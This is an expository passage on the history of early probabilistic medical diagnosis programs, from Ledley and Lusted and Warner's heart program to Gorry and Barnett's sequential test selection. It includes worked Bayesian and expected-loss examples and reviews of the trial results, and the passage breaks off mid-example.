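# Early probabilistic expert systems in medicine: how sequential diagnosis programs, Internist-1 and Pathfinder chose their questions

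## What did a diagnosis program of the early 1960s do, and what did it leave to the doctor?

Early probabilistic expert systems in medicine were computer programs that took in facts about a patient and worked out which diseases could explain them. Researchers built them from about 1960 to the early 1990s. Some also chose what the doctor should ask or test next, including the sequential diagnosis program of Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett (1967–68); Internist-1 (1970s to 1982), which covered much of internal medicine; and Pathfinder (from 1983), which covered diseases of the lymph nodes. The programs that came just before these three did not choose questions or tests, but they introduced the arithmetic that later researchers adopted, rejected and eventually came back to.

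A doctor making a diagnosis reasons backwards, from findings to the disease that produced them. A finding is anything one can observe about a patient, such as a symptom, a physical sign or a test result. Textbooks mostly go the other way, from a disease to its findings. Szolovits, in *Differential Diagnosis*, a 2019 lecture at MIT, describes the usual practice as listing what might be wrong with the patient and then trying to work out which item it is. That list is called the differential diagnosis.

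### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, turns the textbook direction round. Take a clinic where every patient has either disease A or disease B, and 80 in every 100 have A. The prior probabilities, meaning those that hold before anyone looks at the patient, are then 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose 10% of patients with A have a rash, and 90% of patients with B. Out of 100 patients, 8 have A and a rash, and 18 have B and a rash. A patient with a rash is therefore one of 26 people, 18 of whom have B. The posterior probability of B, the one that holds once the rash is taken into account, is 18/26, or 0.69:

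P(B | rash) = P(B) × P(rash | B) / [P(A) × P(rash | A) + P(B) × P(rash | B)] = 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69

The absence of a rash is evidence too. It leaves 72 patients with A and 2 with B, so the probability of B drops to about 0.03.

Real patients have many findings. To use a rash and a fever together, a program needs to know how often the two occur together in each disease. With 50 yes-or-no findings, there are about a quadrillion possible combinations per disease, and no hospital has records on that scale. Programs can avoid this problem by assuming conditional independence, which means that among patients with the same disease, having one finding makes another neither more nor less likely. If 30% of patients with A and 60% of patients with B have a fever, then rash and fever occur together in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the first group and 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the second. For a patient with both, the probability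 of B is 0.82. A program can also take the findings one at a time, using the 0.69 probability after the rash as the prior for the fever, and get the same 0.82. As Szolovits notes, this method relies on the same independence assumption.

The assumption requires findings to be independent only within each disease. Across the clinic as a whole, fever can be more common among patients with a rash (51%) than among patients generally (36%), because both findings are associated with B, without making the calculation wrong. Errors arise when findings go together within a disease. If "rash" and "red skin" are listed as separate items but always occur together, the multiplication counts one piece of evidence twice, and the probability of B comes out at 0.95 when it should have stayed at 0.69.

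Adding the assumption that each patient has exactly one disease from the list gives the simple Bayes model, also known as naive Bayes. The model is appealing because it needs few numbers. For 33 diseases and 50 findings, it takes 1,650 conditional probabilities and 33 priors.

Choosing a diagnosis depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as how probable each disease is. The expected loss of a diagnosis is the sum of the losses from each possible error, weighted by their probabilities. For the earlier patient, whom nobody has examined, A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.2. If missing B means a loss of 100 units and missing A a loss of 20, diagnosing A has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and diagnosing B has one of 0.8 × 20 = 16. B is therefore the better choice, although A is four times as likely.

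Such choices can depend on a single valuation. Szolovits describes an elderly man with a gangrenous foot at a Boston hospital in the late 1970s, whose doctors used expected utility, which is expected loss with the sign reversed. The man valued life without the foot at 850, on a scale where death was 0 and health was 1,000, and trying drugs first came out ahead of immediate amputation. If he had valued it at 900, immediate amputation would have come out ahead.

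Entropy measures how uncertain the list of diseases is, without considering costs. It is the sum, in bits, of each disease's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability's inverse. Two equally likely diseases give 1 bit, and a certain diagnosis gives 0. The clinic's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.72 bits. Finding a rash raises entropy to 0.89 bits because it brings the two probabilities closer together, while finding no rash lowers it to 0.18. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the average entropy after looking for a rash is about 0.36 bits.

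### Ledley and Lusted's proposal

Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued for this approach in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (1959), which split the doctor's reasoning into symbolic logic, probability and value theory. The logical step is to write medical knowledge as statements that link diseases to findings ("nobody has disease B without a fever"), add the patient's own findings, and work out which diagnoses remain possible. Bayes' rule then ranks those diagnoses by probability, and the doctor uses value theory to choose the action with the highest expected utility. For a doctor who could not supply probabilities, Ledley and Lusted turned to the maximin principle from game theory, which is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is the least bad.

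Forty years later, in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, Fieschi and Gouvernet drew two practical points from the article. Ledley and Lusted thought most diagnostic errors came from diseases the doctor never considered, so the stored knowledge had to be exhaustive. They also expected a disease to produce a given finding about equally often everywhere, but the prior probabilities of diseases to vary with the place, the season and the practice, so someone had to keep those up to date.

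Fieschi and Gouvernet consider the scheme's most important gap to be that it takes all the findings at once and does not address how the doctor should gather them. They attribute this partly to the computers of the time, which ran jobs in batches and so could not support a back-and-forth with the user. In a second article that November, *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) had already suggested that computers might help with weighing the alternatives during the stages of diagnostic testing. The first working programs used the probabilities but did not act on that suggestion.

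### The heart program in Salt Lake City

Within two years, Homer Warner's group at the Latter-day Saints Hospital in Salt Lake City had a program running that diagnosed congenital heart disease (malformations of the heart present from birth). This was a good choice because surgery or catheterization (passing a thin tube into the heart to measure pressures and oxygen) could later show which diagnoses had been right.

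*A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, published by Warner, Toronto and colleagues in 1961, printed the program's whole table, with a probability for every pairing of 33 disease categories and 50 findings. One category was a normal heart, with a prior probability of 0.10 because a tenth of the patients whom doctors sent to the laboratory turned out to have nothing wrong. Three of the findings were age bands. The probabilities came from published case series, the laboratory's own 1,035 patients and, for rare defects, estimates of how the malformation should affect the circulation.

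The table was less statistical than that suggests. In *Computer Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, a 1968 account of the same program, Veasy, Warner and Toronto admit that the literature had disappointed them and that most of the figures for findings were what they considered logical and consistent with their experience. Their prior probabilities changed a good deal as cases came in. The figure for atrial septal defect, a hole between the heart's upper chambers, rose from 0.081 to 0.160 after a review of the first 637 patients.

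Some findings exclude one another, which violates the independence assumption. The list had four kinds of cyanosis (a blue tinge from blood short of oxygen), which were mild, severe, intermittent and differential. If the doctor ticked "severe", the program used that probability and ignored the other three, since "severe" already ruled them out. If the doctor ticked none, it subtracted the sum of the four probabilities from 1 to get the probability of no cyanosis. For a hole between the heart's lower chambers combined with a narrowed pulmonary valve, the table lists the four probabilities as 0.25, 0.25, 0.10 and 0, so the probability of no cyanosis is 0.40. Treating the four as independent would have given 0.51. In the later version, ticking two items from one such group made the computer print "symptom error" and stop.

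Warner and colleagues combined findings that always occur together. Clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, appeared in the same patients as severe cyanosis, so they included it in the definition of severe cyanosis instead of listing it separately.

Warner's group also tried the calculation with and without the findings a patient lacked. One adult complained of tiredness and orthopnea (breathlessness when lying flat). Using only the findings that were present, the program ranked tetralogy of Fallot, a combined defect, above a simple narrowing at the pulmonary valve. When it also counted the absent findings, the probability of simple narrowing rose to 0.83 and that of tetralogy fell to 0.11. Surgery confirmed the narrowing. Without the misleading orthopnea, its probability would have been 0.97. The group concluded that a doctor must evaluate every item on the list accurately in every case.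 They already suspected that orthopnea and four other complaints hurt the diagnosis as much as they helped it.

In 36 cases, the program's top diagnosis was right at least as often as those of three experienced cardiologists who had the same information. The 1961 article gives no counts, and says that so few cases cannot settle the program's accuracy. It also argues that any such test is a test of the table and not of the equation, because the equation follows from the definition of conditional probability. That is too generous to the equation, since Bayes' rule follows from the definition but multiplying the probabilities of the findings together does not, a point critics pressed in the 1970s.

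Later reports were more confident. Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964), in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, reported that the program diagnosed as well as an experienced specialist. They also suspected that the physicians in the study had improved, partly from preparing data for the computer and seeing its answers. The program's performance depended heavily on who examined the patient. Veasy and colleagues found that it did worse with a second-year resident's checklist than with a senior cardiologist's. A doctor still had to examine the patient, and because physician and computer worked from the same observations, the study compared only their reasoning.

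One refinement let a doctor who was unsure of a finding grade it between 0 and 1. A grade of 0.5 contributed the same factor to every disease, so the finding dropped out of the calculation.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

The best-tested program of this type came a decade later, from the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds. It applied Bayes' rule to seven common causes of sudden abdominal pain, among them appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation and "non-specific" pain that needs no surgery. Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, stresses how carefully the team prepared it. They checked whether different clinicians interpreted each item the same way and discarded any item that they interpreted differently. The probabilities came from real patients, and performance dropped significantly when the team substituted clinicians' estimates. That result raises doubts about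 a table like the one in Salt Lake City.

The trial ran for eleven months of 1971 and included 304 emergency patients. A research team entered what the registrar, a mid-grade surgeon, had found on first seeing the patient, and kept the computer's answer from the doctors so that it could not influence treatment. The computer's top diagnosis matched the final one in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The registrars, working from the same findings, were correct in 77.0% of cases. The most senior clinician to see each patient was correct in 79.6%, often after a few more hours in which the illness had become clearer.

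The computer confused appendicitis with non-specific pain less often than the senior clinicians did, in both directions. It took non-specific pain for appendicitis 6 times against their 27, and appendicitis for non-specific pain once against their 6. Caution therefore doesn't explain the clinicians' record. A missed appendicitis is worse than an unnecessary operation, but they made more of both errors, so the computer has the lower loss on this pair of diagnoses however one weights them. Eight of the computer's 25 failures were patients with conditions outside the seven it could name.

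Some of the benefit may have come from the structured form rather than the Bayesian calculation. According to Hasman, clinicians did better just by using the form, probably because it got them to record more of the relevant facts. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) later compared periods before and after the system arrived at eight centres, with 16,737 patients in all. Hasman reports that diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65% and the rate of needless abdominal operations halved. A before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the effect of the form from that of the calculation. Despite the reported gains, few doctors used the program routinely. The desktop version took five minutes per patient, too long for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 a day.

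### A fixed list

In both cities the doctor worked through the same items for every patient, and the computer did nothing until the form was complete. People decided which findings were worth collecting, once for all patients rather than case by case. By 1968 Veasy and colleagues had dropped nearly all the patients' complaints, though not squatting, from their list and were removing four more signs that added little.

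Batch computing cannot fully explain why the program asked its questions in a fixed order, because the Salt Lake City group also had an on-line version that did the same. A doctor at a small screen saw the findings in groups of five to seven, marked the ones present and called up the next group. After the first group, the computer had enough information to revise the probabilities and skip questions that no longer mattered, but it still showed the next group in sequence and calculated only at the end. Gorry and Barnett later used Warner's table in a program that chose each question based on the answers so far.

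## How did Gorry and Barnett's program choose the next test?

Homer Warner's table listed how often each heart disease produces each finding, but not how burdensome each finding is to obtain. That omission was tolerable for findings from a routine examination, but not for those that required a biopsy or an exploratory operation. In *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Gorry (1967) pointed out that the medical programs of the time needed all their data before they could start, so a patient might undergo an X-ray whose result made no difference. He proposed sequential diagnosis, which means choosing each question or test based on the answers so far and deciding when to stop.

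The work was Gorry's doctoral thesis at MIT. Octo Barnett of the Massachusetts General Hospital obtained the medical data, and the two men presented the program to doctors the following year. It ran on MIT's time-sharing computer, so a user could type a finding at a terminal and get an answer in the same session. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) describes the program's task as balancing the risk of diagnosing now against the cost of further tests and the value of the evidence they might bring.

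The program followed the same overall cycle as a physician, who assesses the patient, orders a test, and assesses the patient again. In a 1999 commentary on that article, Borst describes this as mimicking a physician. But the program picked each test using arithmetic that no doctor could do. Gorry did not try to copy how doctors think, and wanted people to judge the program by how well it diagnosed.

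### The model

The model is a simplified version of the doctor's problem. The patient has exactly one disease from a known list and keeps it throughout. Each finding is either present or absent. A test reveals one or more findings, always reports them correctly, leaves the patient's condition unchanged and has a fixed cost. The user supplies:

- the prior probability of each disease
- the probability of each finding in each disease
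- the cost of each test
- a loss for every possible mistake, where l(i, j) is the loss from diagnosing disease i in a patient who has disease j

Losses and test costs must be in the same units because the aim is to minimize their average sum. A correct diagnosis can still be a poor one by this standard if the tests cost more than the extra certainty was worth.

The program assumed that tests were accurate. This excluded misread X-rays and laboratory mistakes, but a correctly reported finding could still be weak evidence for a disease. Assuming a fixed cost for each test was a bigger simplification. A second X-ray costs little once the patient is on the table, but the program would have counted its full cost. Gorry listed tests that are cheaper in combination among the things a later version should handle.

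Nothing in the model is specific to medicine, and Gorry meant it to cover faulty machines too. The program held no medical facts, so the user switched from heart disease to bone tumours by loading a different file.

### From findings to probabilities

The program built its information structure, a set of cross-linked lists, from that file. Each disease's entry gives its prior probability and the findings that bear on it. Each finding's entry gives the diseases that can produce it, its probability in each, and the test that reveals it. Each test's entry gives its cost and the findings it can reveal. Because the links run both ways, the program can go from pneumonia to its findings, or from a rash to the diseases that cause one, without searching the whole file.

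The inference function applies Bayes' rule after every new finding. In one of Gorry's examples, a disease starts with a probability of 0.8, rises to 0.82 after one finding, falls to 0.75 after another, and then drops to 0.25 after a finding that occurs in 10% of patients with that disease and 90% of patients with the only alternative. The order of the findings affects the intermediate probabilities but not the final ones. A disease that looks improbable halfway through may therefore turn out to be the diagnosis, so dropping diseases early is risky.

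The program treated findings as conditionally independent unless the user specified otherwise. Warner's group had handled mutually exclusive findings with rules for a completed form, but a sequential program often has to interpret one finding before anyone has looked for the others. Suppose a disease produces either finding X, with probability 0.7, or finding Y, with probability 0.3, but never both. If X turns up and nobody has checked for Y, the program uses 0.7. If Y then turns up too, it uses zero, which rules the disease out. The program treated any stated relationship as true until the findings contradicted it. Users could define other relationships in the same way, such as a rash that follows a fever by two days in a particular disease.

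### Findings that belong to different diseases

Users linked each disease only to relevant findings. Nobody would link tuberculosis to a sore ankle, for example, and the program treated a missing link as a probability of zero. A single finding could therefore remove most diseases from the list, which left far fewer tests to evaluate. But a patient with tuberculosis can also twist an ankle, and applying Bayes' rule literally would then eliminate tuberculosis permanently.

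Gorry considered giving a finding a small probability, instead of zero, for diseases it was not linked to. That would keep tuberculosis on the list, but also nearly every other disease. Dropping every disease that fell below some minimum probability would shorten the list again, but it might remove the right disease before the program had the evidence for it.

His pattern-sorting function instead divides the findings into groups so that at least one disease can explain all the findings in each group. For a patient with a cough, a fever and a sore ankle, the cough and fever might form one group and the ankle another. The program calculates disease probabilities for each group separately, ignoring the findings outside it. It then chooses which group to pursue. *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) describes a version that multiplies each disease's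 probability by a measure of its seriousness, taken from the table of losses. This version then adds up the results for each group and picks the group with the highest total.

The program can therefore choose a group with few findings over a larger one. In an artificial problem with six diseases, it set aside a group of three findings to pursue a single finding, because that finding left a 24% chance of a disease that was 100 times as serious to miss as any of the others.

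After reaching a diagnosis for one group, the program regroups the leftover findings and starts on those. It can therefore find two diseases in the same patient, one after the other, although the calculation within each group still assumes a single disease. If a later finding rules out the earlier diagnosis, the program returns the findings behind that diagnosis to the pool. Gorry admitted that he had somewhat neglected this grouping function and that it needed more study, especially in complicated cases. Grouping affects the choice of questions because the program evaluates tests only against the diseases of the group it is pursuing.

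### Looking one test ahead

The test selection function ranks every test that might help, along with the option of stopping. In its simplest setting it works like this:

1. Find the expected loss of stopping now, which is the loss of the best diagnosis on the current probabilities.
2. List the relevant tests, leaving out any that the user has already run.
3. Take a test from the list and work out how probable each of its results is.
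4. For each result, update the disease probabilities as if that result had come in, and find the diagnosis with the least expected loss.
5. Multiply each of those losses by the probability of its result, add them up, and add the cost of the test.
6. When every test has a total, compare the lowest total with the loss of stopping.

If stopping has the lowest figure, the program gives its diagnosis. Otherwise it requests the test with the lowest total, the user types in the actual result, and the routine starts again. In symbols, the total for test t is

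cost(t) + Σᵣ P(r) × minᵢ Σⱼ l(i, j) × P(j | r)

where r stands for the possible results of the test, i for the diagnoses the doctor could make and j for the diseases the patient could have.

A test's value of information is the expected loss from diagnosing now minus the expected loss from diagnosing after the test, not counting the test's cost. A test is worth running if its value of information is greater than its cost. This method is called one-step lookahead, or myopic selection, because it judges each test as if the doctor had to make a diagnosis right after it.

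In the earlier clinic example, disease A has a probability of 0.8 and disease B has 0.2. If any wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 100, stopping now and diagnosing A has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Test T costs 2 and, like the rash in that example, is positive in 10% of patients with A and 90% of patients with B. Of every 100 patients, 26 test positive, and the best diagnosis for them is B, which is wrong for 8. The other 74 test negative, and the best diagnosis for them is A, which is wrong for 2. The test therefore reduces wrong diagnoses from 20 to 10 per 100 patients, and the expected loss falls from 20 to 10. Adding the cost of the test gives 12, which is still less than 20, so the program requests the test.

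Test U is positive in 30% of patients with A and 60% of patients with B. Out of 100 patients, 80 with A and 20 with B, 36 test positive (24 with A and 12 with B) and 64 test negative (56 with A and 8 with B). A is the best diagnosis in both groups, and it is wrong for 12 + 8 = 20 patients, as many as without the test. U therefore has a value of zero, and the program will not choose it if it costs anything.

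Running T first does not make U worth running. If T is positive, B has a probability of 0.69, and a negative U would only lower it to 0.56. If T is negative, B has a probability of 0.03, and a positive U would only raise it to 0.05. U would not change the diagnosis in either case, so the program stops after one test. In general, under one-step lookahead, a test has value only if at least one of its results would change the diagnosis.

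### Expected loss and entropy

U still changes the probability of B, raising it from 0.2 to 0.33 if the result is positive and lowering it to 0.125 if negative. On average, entropy falls from 0.72 bits to 0.68. For a program that chose tests to reduce entropy, U would be weak but useful, and the program would run it if no better test were available. Under Gorry's criterion U is useless, because the patient gets the same diagnosis either way.

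That conclusion depends on the losses. With the unequal losses used earlier for this clinic, 100 for missing B and 20 for missing A, the best diagnosis before any test is B. A negative result on U changes the best diagnosis to A, so the test has some value.

| Test | Value if every error costs 100 | Value if missing B costs 100 and missing A costs 20 | Average reduction in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
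| T | 10 | 12.4 | 0.36 bits |
| U | 0 | 3.2 | 0.04 bits |

The two criteria can differ by much more than this. Gorry imagines a patient who has one of three viruses, all with the same treatment. If the three are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits, and a perfect test would remove all of it. But the test has no value because confusing the viruses does no harm. Even if the treatments differed, the test would not be worth running if it cost more than the harm from choosing the wrong treatment.

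Entropy also gives no natural point at which to stop testing. Any further reduction, even 0.04 bits, counts as an improvement, and entropy provides no way to weigh that reduction against a day in hospital. Because the program puts losses and costs in the same units, it can rank stopping alongside its other options.

The best argument for entropy is that it does not need a table of losses, which Gorry acknowledged is very hard to draw up. Someone has to put a missed cold, a missed cancer and the cost of every test on one scale. The loss from a mistake may depend on whether the patient comes back when the symptoms persist. Patients, doctors and society may also value the same outcome differently, and Gorry did not settle whose losses the program should use. He still thought the table worth drawing up, because experts already act on implicit losses, and writing them down might expose inconsistencies.

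For most of his own trials he assigned a penalty of 100,000 to any wrong diagnosis and 1 to any test, and called the first number "quite arbitrary". On those figures, a test is worth running if it lowers the chance of an error by more than 1 in 100,000. The program could weigh the burden of a test against the harm of a mistake, but these trials barely used that ability. Still, choosing tests by entropy also involves a judgement about what matters, and a worse one than most doctors would make, because it gives cancer no more weight than a cold.

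### Why the program could not search every sequence

One-step lookahead is a shortcut, because finding the best plan requires considering whole sequences of tests, including what to do after each result. A decision tree shows all these sequences. At a decision node, the doctor either stops testing or runs one of the remaining tests. Each test leads to a chance node ("nature's node", in Gorry's terms) with a branch for every result, and each result leads to a new decision node with updated probabilities.

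To find the best plan, one works backwards from the ends of the tree. At a chance node, one averages the losses over the possible results. At a decision node, one keeps the option with the lowest loss, including the costs of the tests. Gorry called this "folding back" the tree and considered its difficulty purely computational.

With n yes-or-no tests, each run at most once, there are n choices for the opening test, n − 1 for the next and so on, and every test doubles the number of branches. The number of decision nodes at depth k is therefore

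2ᵏ × n! / (n − k)!

Ten tests give 20 nodes at depth 1, 360 at depth 2, 5,760 at depth 3 and 967,680 at depth 5. At each node the program has to calculate a new probability for every disease still on the list. Gorry thought that finding the best decision might often require a depth of 5, which would mean nearly 60 million nodes with twenty tests.

These counts somewhat overstate the difficulty, because many nodes are duplicates. A positive T followed by a positive U gives the same probabilities as those results in the opposite order. Merging such nodes divides the count at depth 5 by 120, leaving 8,064 for ten tests. Across all depths, ten tests allow only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different situations, since each test is positive, negative or not yet run. Gorry mentions that dynamic programming, which solves each repeated subproblem once, suits the problem. With it, a full search with ten tests might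 have been feasible. But his bone tumour problem had 32 tests, which would allow about 1.9 quadrillion situations even with only two results per test.

### Limits on depth and breadth

The program dealt with this by searching only part of the tree. The user set how many tests ahead it looked (the depth) and which tests it considered at each node (the breadth), and could change both settings during a diagnosis.

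At a depth of 2, the program evaluates pairs of tests, choosing the second based on the result of the first. At any depth, it assigns each node where the search ends the expected loss of the best diagnosis there. Gorry acknowledged that this assumes testing will end at that point, which is usually false. As a result, a test that helps only in combination with another can look worthless, and the program may stop testing too soon.

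Even a depth of 1 took a lot of computing for a program that had to respond while the user waited. In the heart disease problem, up to 35 conditions could still be possible. Gorry calculated that with twenty relevant tests of two results each, the program had to create 40 sets of 35 probabilities before it could ask a question. Going to depth 2 would add 1,520 sets. He found that deeper searches took too much computing for heart disease, so he kept to a depth of 1.

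The user set a threshold probability to limit how many tests the program considered. The program considered a test only if it was relevant to at least one disease above the threshold. For example, if three diseases have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a threshold of 0.25 excludes tests relevant only to the least likely disease. This limits the tests only loosely, because a test that is also relevant to one of the other two diseases remains, and similar diseases tend to share tests. Setting the threshold above 1 made the program consider only tests relevant to the diagnosis it would give if it stopped testing at that point.

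The threshold can cause the program to overlook a disease. In Gorry's example, a doctor doesn't order a chest X-ray because tuberculosis seems unlikely, and without the X-ray it continues to seem unlikely. Gorry thought all shortcuts of this kind had this problem. He suggested starting with a threshold near zero and a depth of 1 while many diseases are still possible, then raising both as the list shrinks.

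He also tried a shortcut in which the program set aside any test it judged no better than stopping. When no worthwhile tests were left, the program brought back the ones it had set aside earliest. He reasoned that the probabilities had probably changed most since those tests were set aside.

A sample session in the thesis uses the ordinary settings. A patient in their thirties has a small, round tumour in a flat bone. From these and a few other findings, the program gives giant cell tumour a probability of 0.62, chondroblastoma 0.26 and chondrosarcoma 0.09. The user sets the depth to 1 and the threshold to 0.10, which excludes tests that bear only on chondrosarcoma or less likely diseases. The program asks about a sclerotic rim, a border of dense bone around the tumour. There is one, which raises chondroblastoma to 0.55 and lowers giant cell tumour to 0.37. The program then asks about Codman's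 triangle, a wedge of new bone at the tumour's edge. There is none, and giant cell tumour rises to 0.78. The program stops there and gives giant cell tumour as its diagnosis.

### Testing one suspicion

Before choosing a test, the program printed "ANY IDEAS". A doctor who suspected a particular disease could name it, and the program would look for the test best suited to proving or disproving it. In the sample session, the user had no disease to suggest.

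This took only a small change to the routine. The program reduced the list to two entries, the named disease and everything else, and temporarily set the loss for every error to the same very high figure. Tests that mainly distinguished the other diseases from one another then lost their value, and the costs of tests had little effect on the choice.

Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and a test is positive in everyone with A, nobody with B and half the patients with C. In the ordinary mode, with a loss of 100 for any wrong diagnosis, stopping without the test means diagnosing A, with an expected loss of 60. The test lowers this to 25 because it separates A from B perfectly. If the doctor asks only whether the patient has C, the same test doesn't help. The chance of C is 24% after a positive result and 26% after a negative one, so "not C" is the better answer either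 way.

The option works less well for a rare disease. If C has a probability of 2% and no single test can raise that above 30%, "not C" is the better answer whatever the result, so every test has a value of zero at a depth of 1. The program can then rank the tests only by their costs, although a doctor who asks about a rare disease presumably has a reason to.

Users could also turn down a test if the hospital could not perform it or the doctor disagreed with the choice. The routine kept the totals for all the options, so the program then offered the next best one.

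## Did choosing tests one at a time save tests without costing accuracy?

Gorry ran the program on 21 real patients, once with every finding typed in at the start and once letting the program choose its own tests after a few opening ones. By his account, the leading diagnosis hardly ever changed, and the program needed about half as many tests for bone tumours and fewer than half for heart disease. Even with every finding, though, the program could reach a wrong diagnosis, and for heart disease it usually did.

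| | Bone tumours | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12 | 9 |
| Possible diagnoses | 9 | 35 |
| Average tests with every finding | 30 | 33 |
| Average tests when the program chose | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| Patients correctly diagnosed with every finding | 10 | 3 |
| Patients correctly diagnosed when the program chose | 10 | 3 |

### Bone tumours

The bone tumour data came from G. S. Lodwick of the University of Missouri, whose group had spent years working out how often each finding occurs in nine types of tumour. The data covered 53 findings, all from X-rays except the patient's age, and 32 tests to reveal them. Lodwick also supplied the records of the 12 patients, each with a pathologist's diagnosis that Gorry treated as correct.

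In the sequential run, the program started with the results of the first ten tests on the list, such as the patient's age and the tumour's size and shape. It then chose each further test by looking one test ahead, considering only tests that were relevant to the leading diagnosis. Gorry looked up each result in the patient's record. As in most of his trials, he set the cost of any wrong diagnosis at 100,000 and the cost of any test at 1.

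For one patient, nearly all the gain in certainty came from a single test. The opening findings gave chondrosarcoma, a cancer of cartilage, a probability of 0.42 and the rarer parosteal sarcoma 0.31. The program then asked whether the mineral in the tumour looked solid. It did, which raised the probability of parosteal sarcoma to 0.91. Two more tests raised it only to 0.93, and the program stopped with the same diagnosis as the pathologist.

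Gorry's averages are slightly off. The tests he lists patient by patient add up to 73, an average of 6.1 per patient, but he prints 7.1. Adding 6.1 to the 9.4 opening tests gives 15.5 instead of 16.7. Either way, the program used about half of the 30 tests it had in the full run.

He also reports that both runs gave identical diagnoses and that 10 of the 12 matched the pathologist's. His printed tables conflict on which 10 the full run got right. In the table for that run, the program is right about patient 2, who had an osteosarcoma, and wrong about patient 10, who had a chondroblastoma. In a later table comparing the two runs, it is wrong about patient 2 and right about patient 10 in both. The later table is probably correct, since it fits the results of a further experiment on the same patients. The score is 10 out of 12 in either case, but if the first table is correct, letting the program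 choose its tests corrected one diagnosis and introduced an error in another.

The program often stopped while still unsure because no single remaining test that it considered could usefully change the diagnosis. It almost never stopped just to save a test, since errors were weighted 100,000 times as heavily as tests. For one patient, it stopped with reticulum cell sarcoma at a probability of 0.68, and the remaining findings would have left that at 0.67. For another, it stopped with chondrosarcoma at 0.80, while the full set of findings gave 0.99. Based on the later table's figures, the remaining findings would not have changed the leading diagnosis for any of the 12 patients.

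Twelve patients are far too few to show that stopping early rarely causes an error. Gorry assigned a loss of 1 unit to each test and 100,000 to an error, so one extra error in about 7,500 patients would cancel out the saving of 13.3 tests per patient. His figures do support the weaker claim that about half the tests were redundant for most of these patients.

He repeated the experiment with ten simulated patients. For each, the program drew a tumour type at random according to the prior probabilities, then drew findings from Lodwick's table. It diagnosed nine of the ten correctly after an average of 17 tests. This is a fair trial of test selection but a poor one of medical accuracy, because real patients, unlike simulated ones, do not fit the table perfectly.

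Saving tests also had little practical value. As Gorry pointed out, nearly all the findings come from one X-ray, and reading another feature from it takes almost no extra effort. Gorry (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project*, made the same criticism of the heart disease trial. Tests in both areas took so little effort that their number and order hardly mattered.

### Congenital heart disease

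Homer Warner supplied nine patients' records along with his table, which by then covered 35 conditions. Follow-up studies such as catheterization or autopsy had established the correct diagnoses. The program began with seven tests of physical signs and chose 5.8 more on average. The total of 12.8 is a fairer figure to compare with the full set of 33 tests than the 5.8 Gorry uses, because it includes the opening seven.

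When it had every finding, Gorry's program gave the same probabilities as Warner's for all nine patients, so its arithmetic was correct. But its top diagnosis was right for only three of them. One of the six mistakes was close, since the program correctly chose tricuspid atresia (a missing heart valve) but missed that the patient's great arteries were also transposed. Others were worse. The program gave a probability of 1.00 to the wrong defect in a patient with a hole between the heart's upper chambers, and for a patient with a normal heart, it gave "normal" a probability of 0.22 and ranked it behind two diseases.

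For each of the nine patients, the program ranked the same disease first when it chose its own tests as when it used all 33, so it made the same six mistakes. "No loss of accuracy" therefore describes only how well a few tests stood in for all 33, and is not evidence that the table and the independence assumption lead to the right disease.

Even that agreement was weaker further down the list. One patient had transposition of the great arteries, which ranked second, with a probability of 0.20, when all the findings were used. In the sequential run, its probability fell below 0.01. For the patient with a normal heart, the probability of "normal" dropped from 0.22 to 0.07. A doctor who wanted a list of possible diagnoses, not just the top one, would have had a less useful list after stopping early.

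The heart problem had almost four times as many possible diagnoses as the bone problem, but the program chose slightly fewer tests for it. Gorry suggests that many of the heart tests may do little to separate similar diseases, and that some may be useful only in combination, which one-step lookahead misses. If he is right about combinations, the program chose few tests partly because it stopped too soon.

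A later session, which Gorry printed in 1972, shows how the leading diagnosis could change. The user typed in ordinary English, with the help of Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program ELIZA, and described a patient of about 65 without cyanosis. The program gave atrial septal defect a probability of 0.68, which rose to 0.85 after the user reported a murmur. An electrocardiogram finding then put atrioventricular communis, a larger defect in the middle of the heart, narrowly ahead, at 0.43 to 0.39. Another murmur raised the probability of atrioventricular communis to 0.71. The next finding the program requested was unavailable, and it recommended a diagnosis of atrioventricular communis, with atrial septal defect still at 0.23.

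No doctor diagnosed the patients in Gorry's trials, so he could compare his program with doctors only indirectly. Warner's and Lodwick's programs had done about as well as experienced physicians, and Gorry's program reproduced their results on these cases. In his thesis, he called this the strongest claim the evidence would support. Five years later, he wrote that the heart results "showed" performance at the level of an expert. Three correct diagnoses out of nine do not show that, although the nine cases may have been unusually hard.

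### When some mistakes are worse than others

Gorry thought it was better to judge a diagnostician by the cost of the tests plus the actual loss from any mistake than by the number of correct diagnoses. Expected loss was unsuitable because it depends on the diagnostician's own probabilities, so a doctor could score well just by being very sure of himself. Gorry could not apply his measure to heart disease or bone tumours because neither had an agreed table of losses. Instead, he made up some losses to see how they changed the program's behaviour.

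In the first of these experiments, missing a chondroblastoma cost 100,000, while missing a giant cell tumour cost 1,000. The program diagnosed seven simulated patients. One had a giant cell tumour, and the program correctly gave that a probability of 0.76, with chondroblastoma at 0.24. It diagnosed chondroblastoma anyway. The expected losses show why:

- diagnosing giant cell tumour: 0.24 × 100,000 = 24,000
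- diagnosing chondroblastoma: 0.76 × 1,000 = 760

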